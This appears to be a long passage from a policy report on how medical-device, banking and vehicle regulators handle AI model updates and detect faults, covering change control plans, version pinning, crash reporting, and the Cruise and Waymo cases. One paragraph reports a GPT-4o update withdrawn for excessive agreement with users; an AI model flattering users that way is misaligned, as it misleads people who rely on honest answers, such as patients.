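Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested, and few models stay the same for long. Developers retrain them on newer data, fix faults and adapt them to new equipment. A device maker may need FDA's permission to release such a change. A bank decides for itself how much checking a change needs, and a carmaker can usually update the software in every car it has sold without asking permission. All of them have a harder problem when a supplier changes the model without consulting them.

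### When a device needs a new submission

The Congressional Research Service explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. The maker of a device with a 510(k) must submit a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, which generally need a supplement to the application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The maker documents smaller changes in its own quality system.

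Retraining a model on 50,000 new scans is usually more than a small change, unlike correcting a label on the screen, because the new version will flag different patients. At the 2025 median of 142 days per clearance, a maker that wanted to retrain its model four times a year would need 568 days of review for each year of updates, so it might reasonably leave a mediocre model unchanged.

In December 2022, Congress wrote predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) into section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker that changes a device under an authorized plan needs no new 510(k) or supplement. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA kept these parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). The August version also has a flowchart to help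 makers decide when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change. FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient or adding a compatible camera. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will install the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA is willing to consider plans for models that update themselves, but advises makers to set firm limits on those updates.

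The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and install the update. It contains acceptance criteria that the maker sets in advance. It also describes how the maker will keep test data away from the developers, who could otherwise learn a lot about a test set by reusing it for successive updates.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Retraining a model to raise fewer alarms and connecting it to a cheaper sensor may each be safe, but together they might cause the model to miss patients who need care.

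A maker can't use a plan to turn a device into a different product. In one of FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that detects when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and discovers that the new version can also predict instability. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability.

### A retraining that passes and one that fails

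FDA's example of the patient monitor uses letters in place of numbers. Suppose the original version detects 90 percent of unstable episodes and gives a false alarm in 12 percent of the hours when patients are stable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, and FDA authorizes a plan with two acceptance criteria:

- False alarms must fall by more than chance could explain.
- Sensitivity must not be meaningfully worse than the original's. The whole 95 percent confidence range for the change must lie above −3 percentage points.

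The maker runs both versions on the same 2,000 recorded episodes. If *b* is the number of episodes that only the original detects and *c* the number that only the new version detects, the range is approximately:

(*c* − *b*) ÷ 2,000 ± 1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ 2,000] ÷ 2,000

Version 2 misses 64 episodes that the original caught and catches 50 that the original missed. A year later the maker retrains the model again. Version 3 misses 110 episodes that the original caught and catches 60 that the original missed.

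| | Original | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes detected, out of 2,000 | 1,800 (90.0%) | 1,786 (89.3%) | 1,750 (87.5%) |
| Change in sensitivity from the original | | −0.7 points | −2.5 points |
| 95 percent range for that change | | −1.7 to +0.3 | −3.8 to −1.2 |
| False alarms in 10,000 stable hours | 1,200 (12%) | 900 (9%) | 600 (6%) |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

The maker can install version 2, update the label and tell users what changed. Version 3 fails because its true loss of sensitivity could plausibly be as large as 3.8 points, although the measured loss is 2.5.

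Version 3 might have passed if the maker had compared it only with version 2. Its detection rate is 1.8 points lower than version 2's, and if it misses 80 episodes that version 2 caught and catches 44 that version 2 missed, the range for that difference is −2.9 to −0.7 points. Several updates could each pass while the device steadily got worse, so FDA asks makers to test each new version against both the original and the previous version.

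The maker must record the failure and leave version 2 in place. It may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged data file. If it releases version 3 anyway, the device would generally be legally adulterated and misbranded, and FDA could seek an injunction or seize it.

Some hospitals might prefer version 3, since nurses may respond faster to real alarms if there are half as many false ones. The maker can argue this to FDA, but it can't widen the 3-point margin on its own, because changing the plan generally needs a new submission too.

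Few companies use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter in which Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices had no plan. They called this a "missed opportunity". One likely reason is that a maker has to know what it will want to change before it has seen the device in ordinary use. A small company may also prefer to get its first product cleared without giving FDA more to review.

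### Changes to a bank's model

Banks don't submit model changes for authorization. Under SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, the timing and extent of validation depend partly on how often a bank changes a model and by how much. The agencies set no threshold for a new validation, so the bank decides when to do one, and it is likely to do less checking if it considers the model immaterial.

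If a bank retrained a validated personal loan model on newer loans with the same variables, it would probably need to repeat the main tests. If it added data on the money flowing through applicants' bank accounts, the validators would also have to examine the new data and how the model uses them.

The bank might instead leave the model unchanged and start using it for loans to small businesses. The earlier tests provide little evidence of how well it works for business owners, whose income may vary greatly from month to month. The agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. They advise banks to consider further analysis of the new use and to review their existing controls. A device maker would need FDA's permission for a comparable change in intended use, while the bank needs only its own approval.

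An update can also affect many applicants without affecting the bank much. Suppose the bank runs 50,000 past applications through the old and new versions of its model, and each approves 60 percent. The new version refuses 1,500 people whom the old one approved, and approves 1,500 whom the old one refused. The decision changes for 6 percent of applicants, but the bank's expected losses may stay the same. A validator who considered only the bank's finances could call the update immaterial. The bank still has to give accurate reasons to the people it now refuses, and it should check whether they come disproportionately from one group.

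Credit law contains one binding duty to revalidate a model. Under Regulation B, a lender whose scoring system uses applicants' age as a predictive factor must periodically revalidate the system and adjust it as needed to keep it predictive. The regulation sets no interval, and a lender can avoid the duty by leaving age out of its model.

### Software updates to vehicles

Many carmakers can update a car's software wirelessly while it is parked. NHTSA doesn't approve these updates in advance, even if they change how the car steers or brakes. However, a manufacturer may not knowingly disable equipment that the car needs to meet a federal safety standard. For example, the rearview camera image must appear within two seconds of the driver shifting into reverse, so an update must not delay it beyond that.

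The law treats a software update that fixes a safety defect as a recall, even if no owner has to visit a dealer. The manufacturer must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists, and must notify owners. In 2021 Tesla sent out an update that helped its Autopilot system detect the lights of emergency vehicles, but did not file a recall. NHTSA wrote to the company that October that manufacturers must file a recall notice when an update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

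The same update to a car's software could be a recall or a routine improvement, depending on whether the old software was defective or just not as good. The carmaker makes that judgment first, and has a commercial reason to call the update an improvement. Machine learning makes the judgment harder, because retraining a driving model on millions of new examples may remove a dangerous behavior that the carmaker never noticed. The carmaker can't report a defect it doesn't know about, and NHTSA won't learn from the update that the old version was dangerous.

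An update can also introduce a fault into a whole fleet at once. A carmaker can reduce this risk by sending the update to a few cars first, but this works better for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose a new version causes one extra crash per 10 million miles. If 10,000 cars receive it and each drives 40 miles a day, there will be about one extra crash every 25 days, which the carmaker could easily mistake for bad luck. If the update then goes to a million such cars, there will be about four extra crashes a day.

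### Operational authorizations

NHTSA has more control over the few automated vehicles that operate under an exemption from the safety standards. In its July 2026 notice, NHTSA explains how it will adjust the conditions of a commercial exemption as the driving system develops.

The published exemption contains a permanent condition that subjects the vehicles to continuing oversight. NHTSA then issues a separate "operational authorization" with detailed terms that fit what the driving system can do at the time. The company can immediately start building and deploying vehicles within those terms. NHTSA can replace the terms later, for instance when the company asks to expand or a safety problem appears, without reconsidering the whole exemption.

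Suppose the first authorization allows a company's shuttles to carry passengers in one district, in dry weather and at up to 35 mph. After a year the company asks to operate them in rain. NHTSA can examine the shuttles' record and their tests on wet roads, then allow them to run in rain but keep the speed limit. If the shuttles begin to stop in front of fire engines, the agency can restrict them again.

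This is more flexible than a device maker's PCCP, in which the maker has to specify its changes and tests in advance, but the company can't know what evidence NHTSA will want for each expansion. The public may also have less influence, because people can comment on an application for an exemption, but the service they comment on may be much smaller than the one NHTSA eventually permits.

The authorizations apply only to vehicles exempted from safety standards. A robotaxi company whose cars meet every standard can therefore retrain its driving model and extend its service to rainy days without an authorization.

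### When the supplier changes the model

Device makers, banks and carmakers that build on a general-purpose model often have their products send requests over the internet to the supplier's computers, where the model runs. In these cases the company has no copy of the model, and the supplier can retrain it, tighten its safety filters or replace it with a newer one.

FDA has faced such a change in its own work. Its staff use an AI assistant called Elsa, which the agency launched in 2025 using Anthropic's Claude. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) reported in March that Google's Gemini was already running in Elsa and would soon be its main model, after the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The column described the switch as rapid and politically driven rather than a routine upgrade.

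Updating a model can change its behavior in ways its users don't expect. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, about as good as guessing. The share of programming answers that would run without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A programmer would delete the marks, but a product that passed the answers straight to other software would have stopped working.

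Those models are long out of date, but later ones have also changed unexpectedly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become too eager to agree with users. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users, but OpenAI had no test specifically for excessive agreement. A medical chatbot that received this update might have started agreeing with patients who wanted to stop taking their medicine.

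### Pinning a version

The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the deployer requests a specific dated version of the model instead of the newest one. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for pinning and for notice of changes. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) recommends that contracts also cover audit rights, incident response and contingency plans. A useful notice clause would also give the deployer early access to the new version for testing, and would apply to changes to filters as well as the model.

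Pinning works only until the supplier retires the version. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. If a device maker needed a new 510(k) for the replacement and submitted it on the first day of a 60-day notice period, a 142-day review would leave the device without an authorized model for 82 days. Testing the replacement before submission would lengthen that gap. A PCCP doesn't help if the replacement fails the acceptance criteria. The maker of the patient monitor could keep using version 2 when version 3 failed, but that isn't possible once a supplier has switched off the old version.

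A pinned model's answers can also change if the supplier runs it differently. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although the company had not intentionally changed the model. In its worst hour, one fault sent 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the models Meta had released.

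A deployer can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, on its own computers, because it then chooses when to update. But it has to secure and maintain the system itself, and the best open models may perform worse than the hosted ones.

### Running the tests again

A deployer that can't prevent changes can try to detect them by running the same tests repeatedly. Innolitics has proposed doing this every night for medical devices. Results from before the sale serve as the baseline, and a sudden drop suggests the supplier has changed something.

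Suppose a device answers 96 percent of questions correctly. Each night the maker gives it 500 questions, drawn at random from a large collection, and investigates whenever it answers fewer than 470 correctly. If the model does not change, chance will cause about four false alarms a year. If accuracy falls to 92 percent, the maker has a 95 percent chance of noticing on the first night. If accuracy falls to 95 percent, the chance is about 13 percent a night, so the maker will take a week or more, on average, to notice that errors have risen by a quarter. The maker could detect small changes sooner by using more questions, but each run would cost more.

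Even a very large test may mislead if it has the wrong mix of questions. When Chen and colleagues first published their comparison, every number in their test was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy seemed to fall from 98 to 2 percent. They later added composite numbers and got the less dramatic figures above. The June version had mostly switched from calling numbers prime to calling them composite, so the original test made it look far worse than it was. A test of only composite numbers would have made it look better than the March version.

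Anthropic's evaluations missed the loss of quality that users reported in 2025, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Repeated tests are therefore most useful for narrow tasks. If a model only turns a patient's spoken glucose reading into a number, the maker can record thousands of patients with different accents and check every result. The maker can't do the same for a chatbot that discusses any symptom a patient mentions.

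### FDA's Question 24

In Question 24 of its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's foundation model that may affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Covington notes that the mechanisms FDA has in mind include contracts and technical controls. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering a range of approaches to changes in generative AI devices, from requiring the manufacturer only to document a change in its quality system to requiring it to get FDA's authorization before making the change.

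The existing rules depend on the manufacturer knowing about a change before it happens. A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) when its device is about to change significantly, which it can't do if it learns of the change afterwards from a failed test. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) identifies a similar gap in FDA's quality rules, which require a manufacturer to verify a device again after a design change, although a generative model's performance may drift without one. Lenz thinks that FDA may have to revise those rules, and that some of the agency's ideas for oversight after sale may need new legal authority.

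A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover some supplier updates. The maker would list "a new version of the supplier's model" as a planned change and promise not to use it until it passed specified tests. But FDA wants each change described specifically, and the maker may not know what the supplier has altered. Hall Render observes that changes to generative systems may be hard to specify fully in advance. The approach is reasonable if the tests cover nearly everything the model does, as they could for a model that records glucose readings. Tests of a general medical chatbot would leave too much of its behavior unchecked.

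Requiring FDA's authorization before a model changes would, in principle, give patients the most protection, but it would bind only the device maker, and the supplier could still replace the model on its own schedule. The rule would work only if the maker used a model it controls or persuaded the supplier to keep the old version running until FDA decided. A large device company might get that agreement, but a startup probably wouldn't.

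## Finding failures and ordering corrections

A regulator can order a correction only after it learns that something is wrong. When a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, the bus driver and the children see it happen, and a camera often records it. When software misses a tumor, the error may go unnoticed until the patient falls ill. A loan applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake.

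### Crash reports

Carmakers have had to send NHTSA "early warning" reports since the early 2000s, but these reveal little about automated driving. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the reports arrive only quarterly and don't identify which vehicles have automation. A carmaker can also leave out a fatal crash unless someone has alleged a defect. NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in 2021 to fill these gaps.

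The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to companies NHTSA has named, including vehicle makers, developers of driving systems and operators of automated vehicles. They must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
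|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | Report by the 15th of the next month if the automated vehicle was alone or struck something | No report |

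The reporting deadline runs from the day a company hears of the crash, even if the source is a news story it hasn't checked. Until 2025, companies had one day to report most of the serious crashes. NHTSA dropped that deadline because it forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Companies that report late or untruthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 a day.

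NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. These are probably the most useful parts of the report for understanding a software fault.

The order covers only crashes, so an operator doesn't have to report a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything. NHTSA can investigate such incidents, but it has to hear about them from someone else.

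### Counting crashes without counting miles

From June to December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. In its notice, NHTSA links seven investigations and seven recalls to its follow-up with companies through July 2026. It doesn't identify those investigations or recalls, so outsiders can't judge how much the crash reports contributed to each one.

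These totals don't show which kind of automation is safer. The automated driving figure includes minor scrapes, while the Level 2 figure covers only the more serious crashes. Far more cars have Level 2 systems. A robotaxi company also monitors its own fleet closely, whereas a carmaker may never hear about a crash in a customer's car.

The counts can't rank companies either, because the order doesn't require a company to report how many miles its fleet drives. Suppose three robotaxi companies report these crashes in a year:

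| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 1 million | 50,000 |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 95 percent range for that rate | 1.4–2.7 | 4.8–18.4 | 0.5–111 |

Company A has the most crashes but the lowest crash rate. Company C has the highest rate, but it has driven so little that it could be safer than A or far more dangerous than B. The gap between A and B might not reflect a difference in safety, for example if A drives mostly in quiet suburbs and B in a crowded city center. The count also includes crashes that weren't the robotaxi's fault, such as when another driver hits it from behind at a red light.

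NHTSA mainly uses the reports to identify individual crashes and patterns that deserve a closer look. This requires truthful reports but not mileage data.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

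Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but not the dragging, and its follow-up report ten days after the crash also left out the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met with regulators on October 3. Staff had planned to show a video of the crash without describing it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

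The permit suspension and software recall described earlier followed within weeks. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to report more about its operations for at least two years. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

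The penalties were small for a company that was spending billions of dollars. California's suspension hurt Cruise much more because it stopped the service immediately. NHTSA's only comparable power over cars that meet the safety standards is a recall, and a software recall can be completed in days.

The 2025 amendment wouldn't prevent a similar omission. A company would still have to report that its car had struck a pedestrian, but its description of what the car did next would go in the narrative, which the company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

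### Waymo and the school buses

When NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation and can demand documents and answers. It can eventually order a recall, which the manufacturer may contest in court. Manufacturers nearly always announce a "voluntary" recall before NHTSA orders one.

Waymo's school-bus recall began with a software update in August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The new predictions worked badly with an existing feature that kept the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to that bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out or its red lights flashing.

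The first known case occurred on September 22, within about a week of the update's wide release. Waymo's monitoring recorded it, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Meanwhile, an Atlanta television station had broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus. According to Michigan Public (2025), NHTSA opened its investigation in October in response to a media report. The Standing General Order did not help NHTSA find these cases because none of the cars had hit anything.

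Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. By December 2, when it decided to conduct a recall, 71 days had passed since the first known case and its cars had received 12 citations for the fault. The recall put the completed repair on the public record.

The repair didn't end the violations. The Austin school district had documented 19 of them by late November and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses. On November 24, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district counted five incidents in November after the update, while Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. By mid-January, the district had counted 24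 in total and was again asking the company to stop, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of the January violations had a different cause. On January 12, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)). Five other vehicles passed the bus, which supports Waymo's point that people often break this law. But a driver's mistake affects one car, while a fault in Waymo's software or its instructions to remote staff can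 affect thousands.

On November 6, 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. The agency hasn't published the total, which it marked confidential according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have worked where the recall alone did not, but undetected violations don't lead to citations.

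### The July letter on emergency scenes

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless systems about another fault that crash reports can miss. It had found "a clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the defense that such scenes are "edge cases", the industry's term for situations too rare to prepare for fully.

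The letter asked developers to fix the problem and present their solutions at meetings NHTSA would schedule by the end of the month. Fischer notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026) that the letter named no company and set no performance standard. NHTSA Administrator Morrison confirmed the planned meetings a week later in an interview carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). On July 30, NHTSA opened its planned update of the voluntary guidance for public comment. A bill introduced in the House would go further, with binding rules and civil penalties.

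Waymo filed two relevant recalls in 2026. One, filed a few days before the letter, covered freeway construction zones and included a better response to emergency vehicles there. The other, filed in November, was meant to make its cars respond better to police officers and others directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer's directions until something briefly obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

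The other recall that day was for a fault involving closed freeway lanes, very similar to the one Waymo had tried to correct in June. The table shows how long the company took to decide on three earlier recalls. The dates come from the school-bus filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

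| Fault | Earliest reported event | Recall decision | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | September 22, 2025 | December 2, 2025 | 71 |
| Driving into flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | April 24, 2026 | 4 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | June 8, 2026 | 58 |

Waymo often acted before it decided on a recall. It restricted freeway driving after the first construction-zone events in April, and again in May after seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes on a single day. It resumed freeway trips on June 25 with new software, but in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways after more of them entered construction zones. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".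 Waymo then halted freeway trips everywhere. As with Cruise, a state permit decision restricted the cars while the federal process had not yet produced a remedy.

### Reports of harm from medical devices

A device manufacturer must tell FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Patients and doctors in private offices may report problems but don't have to. FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

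This system suits failures such as an infusion pump stopping, but diagnostic software can miss a disease while working as designed. If the label gives a sensitivity of 90 percent, users should expect the software to miss one in ten cases of the disease, so a single miss doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

Suppose a clinic uses the eye-disease software from the earlier example to screen 2,400 people a year, of whom 48 have the disease. At a sensitivity of 90 percent, the software misses about five of them. If a new camera reduces the sensitivity to 80 percent, the software misses about ten. The clinic tells all ten that their eyes look healthy and asks them to come back in a year. Some don't return, and a doctor who later finds the disease in the others will probably assume that it developed in the meantime and see no malfunction to report.

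If a radiologist and the software assisting with the scan both miss a tumor, the patient's lawyer will look first at the radiologist, who signed the report. The hospital may not have kept a record of what the software displayed.

The reports that do reach FDA often lack the information needed to diagnose a model's fault. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 (25 percent) potentially involved the AI and that another 148 had too little information to tell. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing their safety. Nearly all of the reports concerned a handful of products.

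Like the crash counts, the database doesn't record how often people use each product. A product with 50 reports may be dangerous, or it may be widely used by hospitals that report carefully.

### Recalls of AI devices

FDA can order a recall if a device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. It seldom has to, since manufacturers usually act first. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must tell FDA within ten working days. As with cars, a software patch can count as a recall.

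*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (John Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices that FDA had cleared by mid-2023. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of them, or 5.8 percent, in 113 separate recalls, mostly because of software problems. Another 2025 study found a similar recall rate for AI devices. The 691 devices also had 489 adverse event reports, of which 458 described malfunctions, 30 described injuries and one described a death.

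Branden Lee and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at 950 devices that FDA had authorized by November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. About 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorization, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

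The early recalls are a reason to doubt that testing before sale finds enough faults, but the 43 percent figure probably exaggerates how early faults appear. Many of the devices had been on the market for only a year or two, so the study couldn't include later recalls. A "measurement error" may also be an ordinary software bug unrelated to machine learning, such as attaching a correct measurement to the wrong patient's file.

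A low recall rate is hard to interpret. The roughly 94 percent of devices that haven't been recalled could be working properly, or nobody may have noticed their faults. The Lee study found many errors in measurements, which a technician can check against another instrument. It's much harder to notice that a model has become slightly worse at finding disease in one group of patients. Under a contract with FDA, ECRI will test devices with data from hospitals. This testing could help because it doesn't rely on a doctor to suspect a fault and report it.

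### What examiners see and the public doesn't

Bank examiners can learn more about a model than FDA or NHTSA usually learns from an incident report. They can ask for the bank's validation reports, list of models and records of overrides, and can interview the validators. Examiners work year-round at the largest banks, while smaller banks generally have a full examination every 12 to 18 months.

Almost none of this becomes public. Federal rules treat examination reports, ratings and matters requiring attention as confidential, and a bank may not publish its own reports or ratings. The main reason is that depositors might panic if they learned of a problem that the bank could fix quietly. The agencies publish formal enforcement orders, but a bank that corrects a faulty model when an examiner asks normally does not receive one. Other banks that use the same vendor's model may therefore not hear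 about the fault.

Loan applicants can sue, or they can complain to a state regulator or to the CFPB, which forwards complaints to the lender. But they have to suspect a problem first, and a refusal notice gives them little reason to. It may list heavy debts as the main reason, which the applicant knows they have, without mentioning that the lender approved other people with the same debts.

Few credit applicants can compare their results with those of someone whose finances they know well. The Apple Card case was an exception. In 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. The couple reasonably suspected discrimination, but only New York's financial regulator had the data to test this. The regulator examined records on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021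 that it had found no unlawful discrimination by the issuing bank, Goldman Sachs.

Outsiders can examine mortgage lending more closely, because federal law makes most large mortgage lenders disclose their decisions along with applicants' race and income. In 2022 Bloomberg used these data to show that Wells Fargo had approved 47 percent of Black homeowners who applied to refinance in 2020, compared with 72 percent of white homeowners. Applicants then sued, blaming the bank's automated underwriting among other things. The bank denied discriminating, and in 2025 the judge refused to let the applicants sue as a class. The public data couldn't establish the cause of the gap in approval rates, because they don't include everything a lender considers.

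No comparable public data exist for credit cards or personal loans. State investigators can demand a lender's records, as Massachusetts did before its settlement with Earnest, but they have to choose which lenders to investigate. Federal agencies no longer look for disparate impact.

### The loans a lender never made

A lender can count the bad loans its model approved, because those borrowers stop paying. But its records don't show which refused applicants would have repaid, since none of them received a loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

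Suppose a lender refuses all 500 applicants with seasonal jobs because its model predicts that 20 percent of them will default, when only 5 percent would have. When the lender back-tests the model on the loans it made, the predictions match the outcomes perfectly, because those loans include no seasonal workers. If the lender retrains the model only on its own loans, the training data will contain no evidence that could correct the mistake.

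To fill the gap, lenders can check credit bureau records to see whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This works badly if the other lenders use similar models and also refused the applicants. Lenders can also infer the missing outcomes from those of approved borrowers, but this assumes that refused applicants behave like approved ones with similar data, which is what lenders need to find out.

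The most reliable method is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would refuse. If the lender in the example gives loans to 200 of the 500 seasonal workers, the model predicts 40 defaults and about 10 will occur, a difference far too large to be chance. At $6,000 per default, the experiment costs $60,000 before interest income, compared with $240,000 if the model had been right. A lender has some commercial reason to run this test, because it is losing good customers. But its managers will see the cost within a year, and no regulation requires the test.

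### Which faults the regulators have caught

The table compares how each system finds and corrects a fault. The delays are rough, since no agency measures them in a comparable way.

| | Who tends to notice first | Typical delay | What the public can see | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | The company, bystanders, police or schools | Days to months | Crash reports, investigations and recall filings, with some details withheld | Software update for the whole fleet; sometimes loss of a state permit |
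| Medical devices | Manufacturer or hospital | Weeks for a breakdown, possibly years for missed diagnoses | Adverse event reports and recalls, without usage figures | Update, correction or removal, usually by the manufacturer's choice |
| Lending: bank safety | The bank's validators, then examiners | About a year, while defaults accumulate | Formal orders only | The bank repairs or restricts the model |
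| Lending: fair treatment | Whoever has data on many applicants | Often years, if anyone notices | Mortgage data, lawsuits and settlements | Changes to the model and payments |

Vehicle regulation has the clearest record of catching machine learning faults. The Waymo filing traces dangerous behavior to a particular software release and explains how a change in predictions caused it. Public records on medical devices rarely give that much detail, and those on lending almost never do. Bank examiners may well have found many faulty models, but nobody outside the agencies can check.

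NHTSA deserves only part of the credit, because Waymo's own monitoring, a television station and a school district detected the school-bus fault without help from the crash-reporting order. The agency's contribution was to investigate, keep asking questions after the recall and make the company explain the fault in public. It has been less successful at making sure corrections work, since violations continued after the school-bus recall and cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the construction-zone recall.

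The difference between the sectors also reflects how visible their failures are. Robotaxis drive in public, and NHTSA would find far fewer faults if they didn't. Most credit and diagnostic models work largely out of sight, so regulators who wait for reports of harm will miss many errors, however quickly the reports arrive. They would have to require checks that look for errors directly, by following up patients the software cleared and lending to some applicants the model would refuse.

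## One general-purpose model in a clinic, a bank and a car

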